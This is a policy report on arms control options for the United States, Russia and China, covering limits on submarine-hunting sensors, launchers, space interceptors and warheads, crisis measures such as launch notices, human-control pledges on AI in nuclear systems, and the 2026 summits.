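### Limits on anti-submarine sensors

States can use satellites to count attack submarines and sonar ships in port and under construction, but not microphones on the seabed. A state could also describe a new network of microphones as equipment for ocean research. China's "transparent ocean" programme shows how hard it would be to separate military from scientific uses.

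A ban on seabed sensors could make missile submarines less safe, because navies also use these sensors near their own coasts to protect their submarines. An agreement would have to restrict sensors by location, and nobody has a good way to check where sensors are in deep water.

Limiting attack submarines would be more practical. In Stefanick's example, cutting their number from ten to five would reduce the chance of finding all five missile submarines within 180 days from 77 to about 28 per cent. But navies also use attack submarines to sink ships, gather intelligence and protect their own fleets. Under such a limit, the United States would give up its largest advantage under water and would want a great deal in return.

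### Missiles, launchers and bombers

Accuracy is what makes conventional missiles dangerous to silos and command posts, but a treaty can't easily limit it because a better guidance system fits inside the same missile. Range is easier to limit because other states can observe test flights. Launchers are easier to count than missiles because they are larger and fewer.

Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi use both ideas in a proposed treaty between the United States, Russia and China. Each country could have the same total number of three things:

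- ground-based launchers of any type that has fired a missile more than 475 kilometres
- launch tubes for ballistic missiles on submarines
- bombers with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres

The treaty would apply equally to nuclear and conventional missiles, so inspectors would not have to examine warheads. Every launcher of a type that had exceeded the range threshold would count, even if it was empty. The proposal sets the threshold at 475 kilometres rather than the traditional 500 to avoid an old dispute over the range of a Russian cruise missile.

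The ceiling would be slightly above the largest force at the start, and each country could choose its own mix. If China built more intercontinental missiles, it would have to give up some regional ones. If the United States wanted more regional missiles, it would have to reduce the long-range forces that threaten China's. A 2021 count found 986 American launchers and bombers and estimated that the Russian and Chinese totals were roughly equal, though with large uncertainties. China has added many silos since then.

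Each country could inspect mobile launchers in each of the others up to ten times a year. Inspectors would choose a base after arriving in the country, and the host would then have an hour to stop launchers from entering or leaving it. The inspectors would check one garage that was supposed to contain launchers and one that was supposed to be empty. Satellites would be enough to check silos, submarines and bombers.

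A country could cheat by hiding extra mobile launchers. In 1988 General Larry Welch, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, told Congress that a secret force large enough to be useful would need hidden bases, crews and missile tests, and would run a high risk of discovery. That argument is stronger for a treaty that allows about 1,000 launchers than for one that allows none, because a few dozen hidden launchers would matter less under the higher limit.

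A country could also build sea-launched cruise missiles, which the treaty would leave out. Acton and colleagues present this omission as a concession to the United States, which in return would count its land-based missile-defence launchers in Europe. But it leaves a large gap for a state worried about conventional attack, since ships and submarines can carry accurate missiles close to its coast. Péczeli suggests a separate cap on hypersonic gliders, which would close another part of the gap.

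The treaty would not limit how many warheads each missile carried, either. If two rivals each had 500 launchers with one warhead apiece, neither could aim more than one warhead at each of the other's launchers. If every missile carried three warheads, each rival could aim three at each launcher without exceeding the launcher ceiling. A return to START I's fixed warhead counts would reduce this problem without new inspections.

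### A ban on space-based missile defence

Acton and colleagues also propose that the United States, Russia and China agree not to test or deploy weapons in orbit against ballistic missiles or gliders. The ban would last 15 years, and the three countries could extend it five years at a time. Sensors that detect and track missiles would remain legal.

This proposal is strongest on clarity and verification. A realistic test requires launching a target missile, which early-warning satellites would detect. If an interceptor hit the missile while its engine was burning, the hot exhaust would suddenly disappear. Radar might detect the debris, and other states could pick up the radio signals carrying test data, even if they could not decode them. A country might try to avoid detection by testing against old satellites, but that would create debris dangerous to its own spacecraft and teach it little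 about hitting a missile during launch.

The 2021 paper argued that no country could deploy hundreds or thousands of interceptors in a short time. Cheaper launches have since weakened that argument. The ban on testing has therefore become more important, because a country that had never tested its interceptors would have little reason to trust them.

Russia and China would probably welcome the ban, so the question is whether the United States would. Its proposers thought the United States would be giving up something it was unlikely ever to build, but others in Washington value the option highly. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) calls for missile defence and an end to accepting mutual vulnerability, because any two of the three largest nuclear powers could together gain a first-strike advantage over the third. Perkovich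 suggests offering China a trade between American interceptors and missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres, which would at least give the United States something in return.

### A ceiling on warheads

The third treaty that Acton and colleagues propose would limit all American and Russian warheads, including those in storage or awaiting dismantlement. New START covered only about 2,700 warheads on missiles, less than a quarter of the two countries' combined total in 2021. The rest included up to 2,000 Russian warheads for shorter-range weapons, compared with about 230 American ones, so Russia would have more to give up.

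Because warhead designs are secret, inspectors would have to count storage containers rather than look at the warheads themselves. This assumes that a warhead off its missile is always in a container. The inspected country would usually gain nothing by claiming that an empty container was full, since the container would count against the number of warheads it was allowed. But during dismantlement, it could submit 100 containers of scrap metal and keep 100 real warheads that its rival thought had been destroyed.

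To keep inspections from revealing secrets, researchers have developed detectors that compare an object's radiation with that of a known warhead and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. These detectors are not yet ready for use in a treaty, and the United States and Russia would both have to trust that they could neither leak secrets nor give false results. In 2020 the two governments agreed in principle to freeze their warhead totals for a year, but they could not agree on how to verify the freeze.

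China might prefer a limit on the material for new warheads. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) version of the proposals would have China and the United States both stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Declarations of existing stocks would reveal only the approximate maximum size of China's arsenal, not the location of its weapons. Inspectors could check that enrichment plants had stopped making weapons material, but they could not fully verify the declared stocks. China has much less material than the United States, so it would lose more from the halt.

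### A right to hide

Treaty limits on launchers can leave a state worse off if reconnaissance improves. Suppose a country wants 50 launchers to survive an attack. If its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, it needs 100. If that chance rises to 90 per cent, it needs 500. Bracken notes that building more weapons is one way to offset better tracking. A treaty limit of 200 launchers would prevent the country from building enough, so only about 20 would survive and it would have a strong reason to leave the treaty.

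A treaty could avoid this by guaranteeing each side's freedom to hide its permitted weapons. Earlier bans on concealment do not necessarily rule out such a guarantee. SALT I and the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which the American arms-control specialist Krepon quotes, contained the same ban, but START I exempted deployment areas from it. The launcher treaty proposed by Acton and colleagues would forbid concealment only at bases.

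A fuller right to hide would also protect the use of decoys. If an attacker can see every launcher and decoy but cannot tell them apart, and fires no more than one warhead at each object:

Expected survivors = *L* × (1 − *q* × *W* / (*L* + *D*))

Here *L* is the number of launchers, *D* the number of decoys, *W* the number of attacking warheads and *q* the chance that a warhead destroys its target. If *q* is 0.9, an attacker with 400 warheads could aim two at each of 200 launchers and leave about two intact. If the owner added 800 decoys, about 128 launchers would survive, so the owner could use decoys to offset better sensors without building more warheads.

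The decoys would have to be convincing. If the attacker's software could rule out nine out of ten of them, the attacker would have to target only the remaining 80, and about 12 launchers would survive the same 400 warheads.

A country could hide real launchers among its decoys, so its rival would want to inspect some. If 40 of the 800 supposed decoys were real, inspecting 30 at random would give a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one. But an inspector who examined a decoy closely could learn how to recognise the others. To reduce that risk, the host could cover the outside and open only the tube to show that it held no missile. Monitoring launcher factories would be less likely to expose the decoys, but Acton and colleagues think all three countries would probably consider it too intrusive.

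The treaty would still have to ban jamming, as START I did, because a state that jammed every radar satellite over its territory would also stop its rival from counting launchers at their bases.

The United States would lose most from a right to hide, because it has the best chance of finding Russian and Chinese launchers. In return, it would get a more reliable count of those launchers, and Russia and China would have less reason to build more of them or to keep them ready to launch on warning of an attack.

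## Which confidence-building measures and rules of conduct could help?

Rival states could make a crisis less dangerous without giving up any weapon or sensor, by avoiding some alarming actions and giving each other advance notice of the rest. Launch notices and keep-out zones around early-warning satellites are the most practical measures, because other states could see a breach. Protected waters for submarines would be much harder to police. Recent pledges of human control over nuclear weapons cover the decision to launch but leave governments free to use AI to find targets.

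### Limiting actions instead of weapons

In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, Kühn and Williams (2024) propose "behavioural arms control", informal steps that address actions that can lead to escalation rather than the weapons a state owns. They think this suits the United States and China because China refuses verified limits on its arsenal, a divided US Congress struggles to approve treaties, and traditional limits may not work for AI. One government can announce a rule by itself and invite others to copy it. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar at the end of the Cold War, when each withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

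This approach avoids some of the problems of capping sensors. Other states can't tell from a radar satellite's orbit whether it is used to find ships or nuclear launchers, but they can see one satellite move close to another.

Informal rules are also easy to abandon. Kühn and Williams acknowledge that somebody has to decide which behaviour counts as responsible, and that powerful states may write the rules to suit themselves. For example, a rule against attacking satellites gives the most help to the country that depends on them most.

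| Measure | Misjudgement or danger it could prevent | How others would notice a breach | What happens in wartime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Leaders misread an accident or a military movement | Nobody answers | Still useful if the line works and leaders want to talk |
| Launch notices | A state mistakes a test for an attack | Warning satellites see the launch | Rivals may not believe a notice |
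| Notices of dispersal exercises | A state mistakes a drill for preparation to attack | Satellites see launchers leave | States suspend them so launchers can hide |
| Satellite keep-out zones | A state thinks its rival is about to blind its warning system | Telescopes and radar track the approach | The rule still applies, but only buys time |
| Submarine sanctuaries | Conventional fighting destroys missile submarines | Ships and aircraft are visible, but quiet submarines may not be | The hunter enters if other enemy forces shelter there |
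| Non-interference with warning and command systems | A limited attack looks like the start of a nuclear strike | Physical damage is obvious, but hidden software may not be | Both sides are tempted to attack systems that also serve conventional forces |
| Talks on testing AI | Leaders trust faulty software | Outsiders can check very little | Talks probably stop, but officials keep what they learned |

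### What the Cold War measures achieved

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required crews to keep clear of each other and not to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships either side could have.

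In 1985 John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said incidents between the US and Soviet navies were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better political relations probably explain part of the early improvement, but the two navies kept using the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement when relations worsened in the 1980s. The agreement did not stop all threatening behaviour. Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American aircraft carriers in the Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, although the two fleets did not fight.

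The agreement did little about submarines following each other under water, the activity that matters most for second-strike forces. In March 1993 the American attack submarine *Grayling* collided with a Russian missile submarine in the Barents Sea. The agreement also did not settle who controlled which waters. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that the Soviet Union claimed. The United States and China have similar disputes. China says crisis prevention should come before crisis management, which Kühn and Williams interpret as a complaint about American naval patrols near its coast.

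The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to Soviet leaders, who might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

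A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may refuse to talk to show anger, or because its officials do not yet know what happened. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) recommends making crisis communications more reliable and secure as well as adding new lines. Convincing AI-generated voices and video make security more important, because a leader has to be sure who is speaking.

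### Launch notices

Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people or software that must identify the launch. In January 1995 Russia mistook a scientific rocket launched off the Norwegian coast for an American nuclear missile. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin within four minutes. According to Acton and colleagues, he activated his nuclear briefcase and ordered missile crews to prepare for launch before the military realised that the rocket was harmless. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

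The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range missile tests, and China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009. As of 2021, China and the United States had no such agreement. The existing agreements also left out hypersonic gliders, whose tests are easier to mistake for an attack than ballistic missile tests because gliders can change course.

Acton and colleagues propose a single notification system for all three countries. Each would give at least 24 hours' notice of space launches, missile-defence tests, and tests of gliders and of ballistic missiles that travel more than 500 kilometres. The notice would include the number of missiles, the launch area and where they are expected to land. The test could take place at any time within a window of up to seven days, and a second notice would follow within 48 hours of the launch.

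An attacker could announce a test as cover for a real strike, but notice of one missile from a known test range would not account for ten missiles, or for one launched from a submarine elsewhere. Such a notice would be less reassuring to a government that feared a single missile could destroy its command post, as Russia's did in 1995.

Launch notices have survived bad relations better than inspections have. When Russia stopped sending New START notices in 2023, it said it would continue to announce missile tests under the 1988 launch notification agreement. In September 2024, China warned the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. These notices require little effort and reveal little, since the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway.

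### Notices of dispersal exercises

Notices could also make it less alarming when mobile launchers leave their bases. START I let a state send such notices after an exercise had begun. A new agreement could require several days' warning, giving the dates and the maximum number of launchers but not their routes.

The drawback is that an unannounced dispersal would then look more threatening. In the earlier example, seeing launchers leave raised the estimated chance of a Chinese attack to 14 per cent if China often dispersed them for harmless reasons, and to 50 per cent if it rarely did. Once China announced its exercises, harmless dispersals without notice would be rare, so the estimate after an unannounced one would move towards 50 per cent.

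A frightened government usually can't give several days' warning, but it could send a message within an hour of the launchers' departure, saying that the move was defensive. After an hour, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, so the message would hardly help an attacker find it. But a state planning an attack would send the same message. The message would be more convincing if the sender also did something that a state planning an attack would avoid, such as leaving some launchers in full view at their garrisons.

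### Keep-out zones around warning satellites

Many of the satellites that detect missile launches or carry nuclear orders are about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. Missiles fired from the ground take hours to get that high, so another satellite already nearby is the greater danger. States often move satellites for ordinary reasons, and in a crisis a harmless move could look like preparation for an attack.

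Acton and colleagues suggest that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from each other's declared high-altitude satellites. A satellite could pass through this 700-kilometre zone on its way elsewhere, but only with 24 hours' notice, at least 250 kilometres from the other satellite, and without a second satellite in any of the other country's zones at the same time. In January 2021, the three countries would have had to move only seven satellites in the 36,000-kilometre orbit to create the zones.

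An approaching satellite would take about a day to get from the edge of a zone to the centre if it saved fuel. It could get there in six hours by burning as much fuel as a communication satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. If the owner of the satellite at the centre checked the zone every two hours, the faster satellite would cover about 230 kilometres between checks, so the owner would have time to move its satellite or ask for an explanation.

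The United States can probably already check most of these zones, but it is less clear whether Russia and China can. Ground-based telescopes have trouble with cloud and daylight, although some infrared ones can track these satellites during the day.

Radar satellites that look for mobile launchers fly much lower, so the zones would not protect them. That may make the rule easier for Russia and China to accept, because in a war they could still attack the satellites tracking their launchers while leaving American warning satellites alone. But the United States might see even those attacks as a threat to its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war.

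### Submarine sanctuaries

A submarine sanctuary is an area of sea where one state's missile submarines can patrol and its rival agrees not to hunt them. Sanctuaries are meant to keep a conventional naval war from gradually destroying one side's missile submarines until its leaders fear losing the rest. The Soviet Union proposed such areas during the Cold War, and the US Navy opposed the idea.

A sanctuary also reduces the area an attacker has to search. If it covered a tenth of a submarine's usual patrol area, the attacker would need only a tenth as many sensors. The United States would be much worse off, because its submarines have far more ocean to hide in. China would give up less, because its noisier submarines would probably stay near home in a crisis anyway.

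A country could see sonar ships and patrol aircraft entering the area where its missile submarines patrol, and the submarines could hear active sonar. It might not notice a quiet attack submarine that was only listening. A ban on sonar ships, patrol aircraft and active sonar would therefore be easier to police than a ban on all submarine hunting, but it would not cover attack submarines, which China has most reason to fear. China could detect some intruders with microphones on the seabed, though a slow-moving American submarine might still get past them.

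In a war, a sanctuary for missile submarines would last only if its owner kept its other forces out. If Chinese attack submarines took refuge there between attacks on American ships, the US Navy would want to go in after them and might sink a missile submarine by mistake. Accepting a sanctuary in the South China Sea could also look like accepting China's claim to those waters.

### Leaving warning and command systems alone

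Kühn and Williams also want the United States and China to discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and attacks on early-warning satellites early in a crisis. A satellite failure is easy to notice, although the owner may not know its cause, while a cyberattack can stay hidden for months. An intruder who only wants to read messages may get in the same way as one who plans to block them, so a government that finds an intruder can't be sure what the intruder wanted.

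A promise not to interfere is weakest when a government has secret access to its rival's command system, because it could make the promise and keep the access. This is also when the danger is greatest. In the wargame with 580 players, the teams with such access took the most dangerous actions. Each side would therefore still have to defend its networks as if no promise existed. In wartime, the promise would be easier to keep for satellites with no conventional mission.

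Weapons tests are easier to observe. Kühn and Williams suggest that both countries pledge not to test missiles that enter low orbit and come down from an unexpected direction. China tested such a system with a hypersonic glider in 2021. In a crisis, these weapons could make leaders fear an attack on their command posts with very little warning.

The United States could also address China's fear of a disarming strike directly by stating publicly that the two countries are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons, as Kühn and Williams recommend. This would weaken the official case for trying to disarm China. But it would not change what American sensors can find, and a later president could withdraw the statement.

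### Talks on testing AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), worry that competition could lead armed forces to use AI before testing it properly. If each side thinks the other is about to deploy a new system, both may cut their tests short. They also point out that a human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous system may keep following its programming after the situation has changed.

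The Incidents at Sea Agreement is an example of rivals cooperating to avoid miscalculation. A modern version could set rules for uncrewed vessels, such as how close they may come to a crewed ship and how their owners should respond to complaints. Covering underwater drones would be particularly useful, because a navy could use them to follow missile submarines. But the submarine's owner might not be able to tell whose drone was following it.

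Wehsener and colleagues suggest shared safety standards, more training for officials, and agreements to give up some military uses of AI. In their tabletop exercise, players trusted advice from people more than advice from machines, and the policymakers they studied did not know enough about AI to judge how good a system was. These findings are from 2023 or earlier, and officials have much more experience with AI now. The findings still support training, because an official who cannot judge a system may reject a good warning or believe a bad one.

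Talks about warning systems are more promising than talks about targeting. Each side benefits if the other's warning system avoids false alarms, so both have a reason to share what they know about testing. But each side wants the other's software for finding launchers to fail. If American officials told China that the US software made many mistakes, Chinese officials might suspect a trick, and evidence that it worked well would give China more reason to fear an attack.

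### What the human-control pledges cover

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was useful because a state that fears losing its leaders might be tempted to build an automatic launch system, and both presidents publicly rejected handing that decision to a machine. Its usefulness is limited because neither country can inspect the other's command system to confirm that humans remain in control.

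A year later, most of the world's governments supported a broader text, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems would not, on their own, initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

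The text received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions at the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, Russia thought nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits for command systems.

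Britain and France have long said they would keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the United States had made the same commitment with China a year earlier, so these votes do not mean that the opponents want machines to launch them. But by late 2025 the American government was more hostile to international rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The American government said the new text risked leading to a "global governance regime".

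Neither the resolution nor the two presidents' pledge mentions targeting. Suppose a program finds China's launchers, assigns a weapon to each and estimates a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the US president read the estimate and ordered an attack, the United States would have kept its pledge because a human made the decision, even if the estimate was wrong. Pakistan objected that the resolution missed risks from AI outside command systems, and AI-driven targeting is an important example.

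The British and French pledges go further, promising human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This wording could cover target lists, since they help to inform a decision. But an analyst who approved 100 positions in ten minutes would also count as involved, despite not having time to check any of them properly.

A conventional attack on nuclear launchers might fall under a weaker rule than nuclear decisions do. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. China's position has become less specific. The 2024 statement named nuclear weapons, but China's November 2025 white paper called only for human control of "relevant weapon systems".

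It is unclear how much AI is already used in nuclear targeting. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to its mission because it helped interpret large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director Daryl Kimball, describes nuclear targeting only as a possible use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) lists targeting among the nuclear-related tasks that AI already supports. Its examples come from the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran, so they show that the technology is available but not that any state uses it to plan nuclear strikes.

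### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, thinks human control is not enough if leaders depend on AI assessments. It wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts regularly look for ways its nuclear systems could cause an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised launch. In older reviews, experts could usually assume that equipment would behave as designed and could be fully tested, but neither assumption is safe for a program that learns from examples and then encounters something new.

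A review could examine targeting software as well as launch controls. Reviewers could feed the software pictures of decoys, remove one of its sensors, or replace a recent map with an old one, then check whether its stated confidence fell along with its accuracy. These tests could expose the kind of overconfidence the US Air Force found in its missile-spotting program. Reviewers could also time how long analysts spent on each target during an exercise.

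A government can start a review without waiting for its rivals, and it benefits even if they do nothing. The results would have to stay mostly secret, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But the government could publish the questions its reviewers asked and say whether the review covered targeting, which would give other states something specific to ask for in return.

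## Would the United States, Russia and China agree?

The three largest nuclear powers could probably agree on measures that require little sacrifice from any of them, such as notices of missile tests. They are much less likely to agree on limits that protect hidden weapons. The United States would have to give up some of its advantage in finding and intercepting missiles, and China would have to reveal more about its forces. In November 2026 their presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits or dates. Six days later, the three governments had not scheduled any talks.

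### The American dispute over damage limitation

By accepting restraint, the United States would give up its lead in finding and destroying hidden weapons in exchange for less threatening Chinese and Russian forces. American specialists disagree about whether that is a good trade, partly because of what it would mean for allies.

The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Using them could bring retaliation against American cities, so an opponent may doubt the promise. In a simple model, a president has reason to keep it only if:

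*V* > *r* × *H*

*V* is the value of saving the ally, *r* is the chance that using nuclear weapons leads to an attack on American cities, and *H* is the harm from that attack. If *V* is 10, *r* is 20 per cent and *H* is 100, the expected harm is 20. That is more than *V*, so the American promise to defend the ally with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. If the United States could destroy enough Chinese missiles to reduce *H* to 40, the expected harm would fall to 8, which is less than *V*, and the promise would become believable.

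This is the best argument for damage limitation in peacetime. An ally that doubted American protection might also build its own nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war began anyway, each missile destroyed before launch could save a city. Lieber and Press want stronger counterforce partly for these reasons.

Other specialists want the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, in which each country can devastate the other even after being attacked. Their best argument is that damage limitation would not reduce the harm enough to matter. If even a small retaliation causes 75 in harm, the expected harm is still 15, and the promise to the ally is no more believable than before. Trying to limit damage also gives China a reason to build more warheads and launch them sooner. In 2016, when China's arsenal was much smaller, Glaser and Fetter opposed trying to keep a damage-limitation capability against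 China.

Both sides of this dispute can cite the Cold War as support. For decades, Soviet missiles could have devastated the United States, yet the Soviet Union never invaded a NATO member. But the United States kept hunting Soviet submarines and mobile missiles throughout that period.

The United States has a stronger case for accepting vulnerability to China than to North Korea, whose arsenal is far smaller. But the same satellites can search both countries. An American president who accepted vulnerability to China but kept improving the sensors aimed at North Korea would have trouble convincing Chinese leaders that anything had changed. Accepting vulnerability could also make China more willing to risk a conventional war over Taiwan, so the United States might need stronger conventional forces to reassure its allies.

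### Why China refuses limits

In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that it was not "fair, reasonable, or realistic" to ask China to join three-way disarmament talks at this stage. The ministry wants the United States and Russia to make large, verifiable and legally binding cuts first, but does not say how large. It says all nuclear-armed states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe".

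A freeze at today's numbers would leave the United States with about six times as many warheads as China. President Trump suggested in November 2026 that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's total. Trump may have been paraphrasing China's general position, so his remark is weak evidence that China made a formal offer.

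China's argument is much weaker for launchers than for warheads. The missile and aircraft estimates at the start of this report add up to about 867 launchers and bombers for China, compared with 745 for the United States. The Chinese figure includes many silos that may be empty and about 200 intermediate-range launchers without a nuclear mission. But a treaty that counted all launchers equally, loaded or not, would not lock China into a much smaller force.

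China also objects to revealing details of its arsenal. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a November 2025 white paper, argues that openness about intentions and policies matters most in current conditions. This position makes sense for a country whose deterrent has long depended on its opponents' uncertainty. But other governments can't check intentions, and secrecy may lead them to overestimate China's forces.

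Instead of numerical limits, China mainly proposes that all five nuclear-armed states recognised by the non-proliferation treaty promise not to use nuclear weapons first. It gave the other four a draft treaty in January 1994 and proposed the idea again in July 2024. Such a promise, if everyone believed it, would remove the fear of a nuclear disarming strike.

The proposal has two major weaknesses. No inspection could show that a government would keep its pledge in a war, and the pledge would still allow conventional attacks on nuclear forces. China already has this policy, but the United States would have to withdraw part of its promise to allies, and Russia would have to give up its threat to answer some conventional attacks with nuclear weapons.

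China and the United States made a similar promise in 1998, when they said they would not aim their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. This did little to protect either country, because American crews can assign a missile a new target within minutes.

### What Russia wants included

Russia treats nuclear weapons, conventional missiles and missile defence as one problem. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025) on strategic stability explains why. The two governments fear that an opponent could destroy many of their weapons with accurate conventional missiles, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, and then intercept the few fired back. They object especially to American intermediate-range missiles based near their borders, which would arrive with little warning, and to allied "kill chains", the networks that connect sensors to weapons.

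A treaty that limited only nuclear warheads would leave most of this threat in place. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, made a similar point in November 2026. He considered it rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported.

The fear is easier to justify for the future than for the present. Even by the lowest estimate cited earlier, 450 Russian warheads would survive an American nuclear attack, and a missile defence would have to stop 93 per cent of them to leave 30. Russia also has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger, because it wants American missiles out of Europe for conventional military reasons too.

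Restraint in surveillance would help Russia protect its 198 mobile launchers. Russia would also give up less than the United States, because it is less able to find its opponent's submarines. Limits on counterforce and warheads would require greater concessions from Russia. It might have to give up some of its large silo-based missiles, which could be used against American silos, and part of its large lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons.

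### The dispute over Golden Dome

In January 2025, Trump launched Golden Dome, a plan for a missile defence covering the whole United States. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) describes an expansion of ground-based interceptors, sensors and command systems. The plan also includes interceptors in orbit.

Trump's executive order presented the system as protection against attack by any opponent and listed a secure American second-strike capability among its aims. The system is easiest to justify as a defence against small attacks. A country that fired three missiles to frighten the United States into retreating could not be sure that any would get through, and a president who could stop them would feel less pressure to retaliate. China is also developing missile defences and describes them in its white paper as purely defensive.

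China and Russia object that Golden Dome ignores the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also point out that the plan includes destroying missiles before launch. To destroy a mobile missile this way, the United States would first have to find its launcher. The executive order called for a "custody layer" of satellites, a type of network designed to track moving targets on the ground. Golden Dome therefore combines missile defence with the surveillance that worries China and Russia most.

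If Pimpale is right that stopping even one missile would take 10,000 orbital interceptors, no constellation of plausible size could stop a large attack. But China has more reason than Russia to worry about what a defence could do against the warheads left after a first strike, because so few of China's survived in the CSIS calculations.

The formula for the size of China's arsenal shows how restraint in surveillance could partly make up for missile defence. Suppose China wants 30 warheads to land and expects American defences to stop 90 per cent of those it launches. If 20 per cent of its warheads would survive a first strike, it needs 1,500. If its launchers were harder to find and 50 per cent of its warheads would survive, it would need 600, slightly fewer than it has now. The United States could therefore keep some defences without driving China to build as much, as long as China was confident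 that its launchers would stay hidden.

### The summits of 2026

American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China broke off the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. According to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), an American official said in April 2026 that the United States had sent Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

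After visiting Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Trump said he had proposed "denuclearization" to Xi and received a very positive response. China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control in his account. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), promised "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China but contained no limits on either country's weapons. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the two governments meant different things by stability. Chinese officials used the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade and politics.

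Less than a week later, Xi and Putin condemned Golden Dome. According to an unofficial translation in *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*, they also regretted that the United States had not voluntarily kept New START's limits after the treaty expired. Russia said it respected China's position on three-way talks, so the United States could not count on Russia to press China to join them.

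The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published in full, has four short points on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

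The table shows how far the year's official texts dealt with AI and surveillance.

| Text | AI | Surveillance or targeting |
|---|---|---|
| China's report on the non-proliferation treaty, April | Repeats the 2024 pledge of human control over nuclear use | Objects to American plans to destroy missiles before launch |
| American fact sheet, May | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chinese–Russian statement, May | Supports international cooperation on AI and its risks | Objects to "kill chains" and to civilian and commercial spacecraft intervening in wars |
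| Shenzhen declaration, November | Nothing | Nothing |

The Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, says the Chinese–Russian statement also promised cooperation on military uses of AI. The objection to commercial spacecraft is the closest these texts come to a limit on surveillance, but it concerns conventional wars such as the war in Ukraine. China's government does see a wider problem, and its 2025 white paper lists military AI and missile defence among the developments that are changing the balance between offence and defence.

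In the remarks Xinhua published before the Shenzhen meeting, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control. He may have dropped the condition, or just wanted to avoid an argument while hosting the summit. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because China had restated the condition only seven months earlier.

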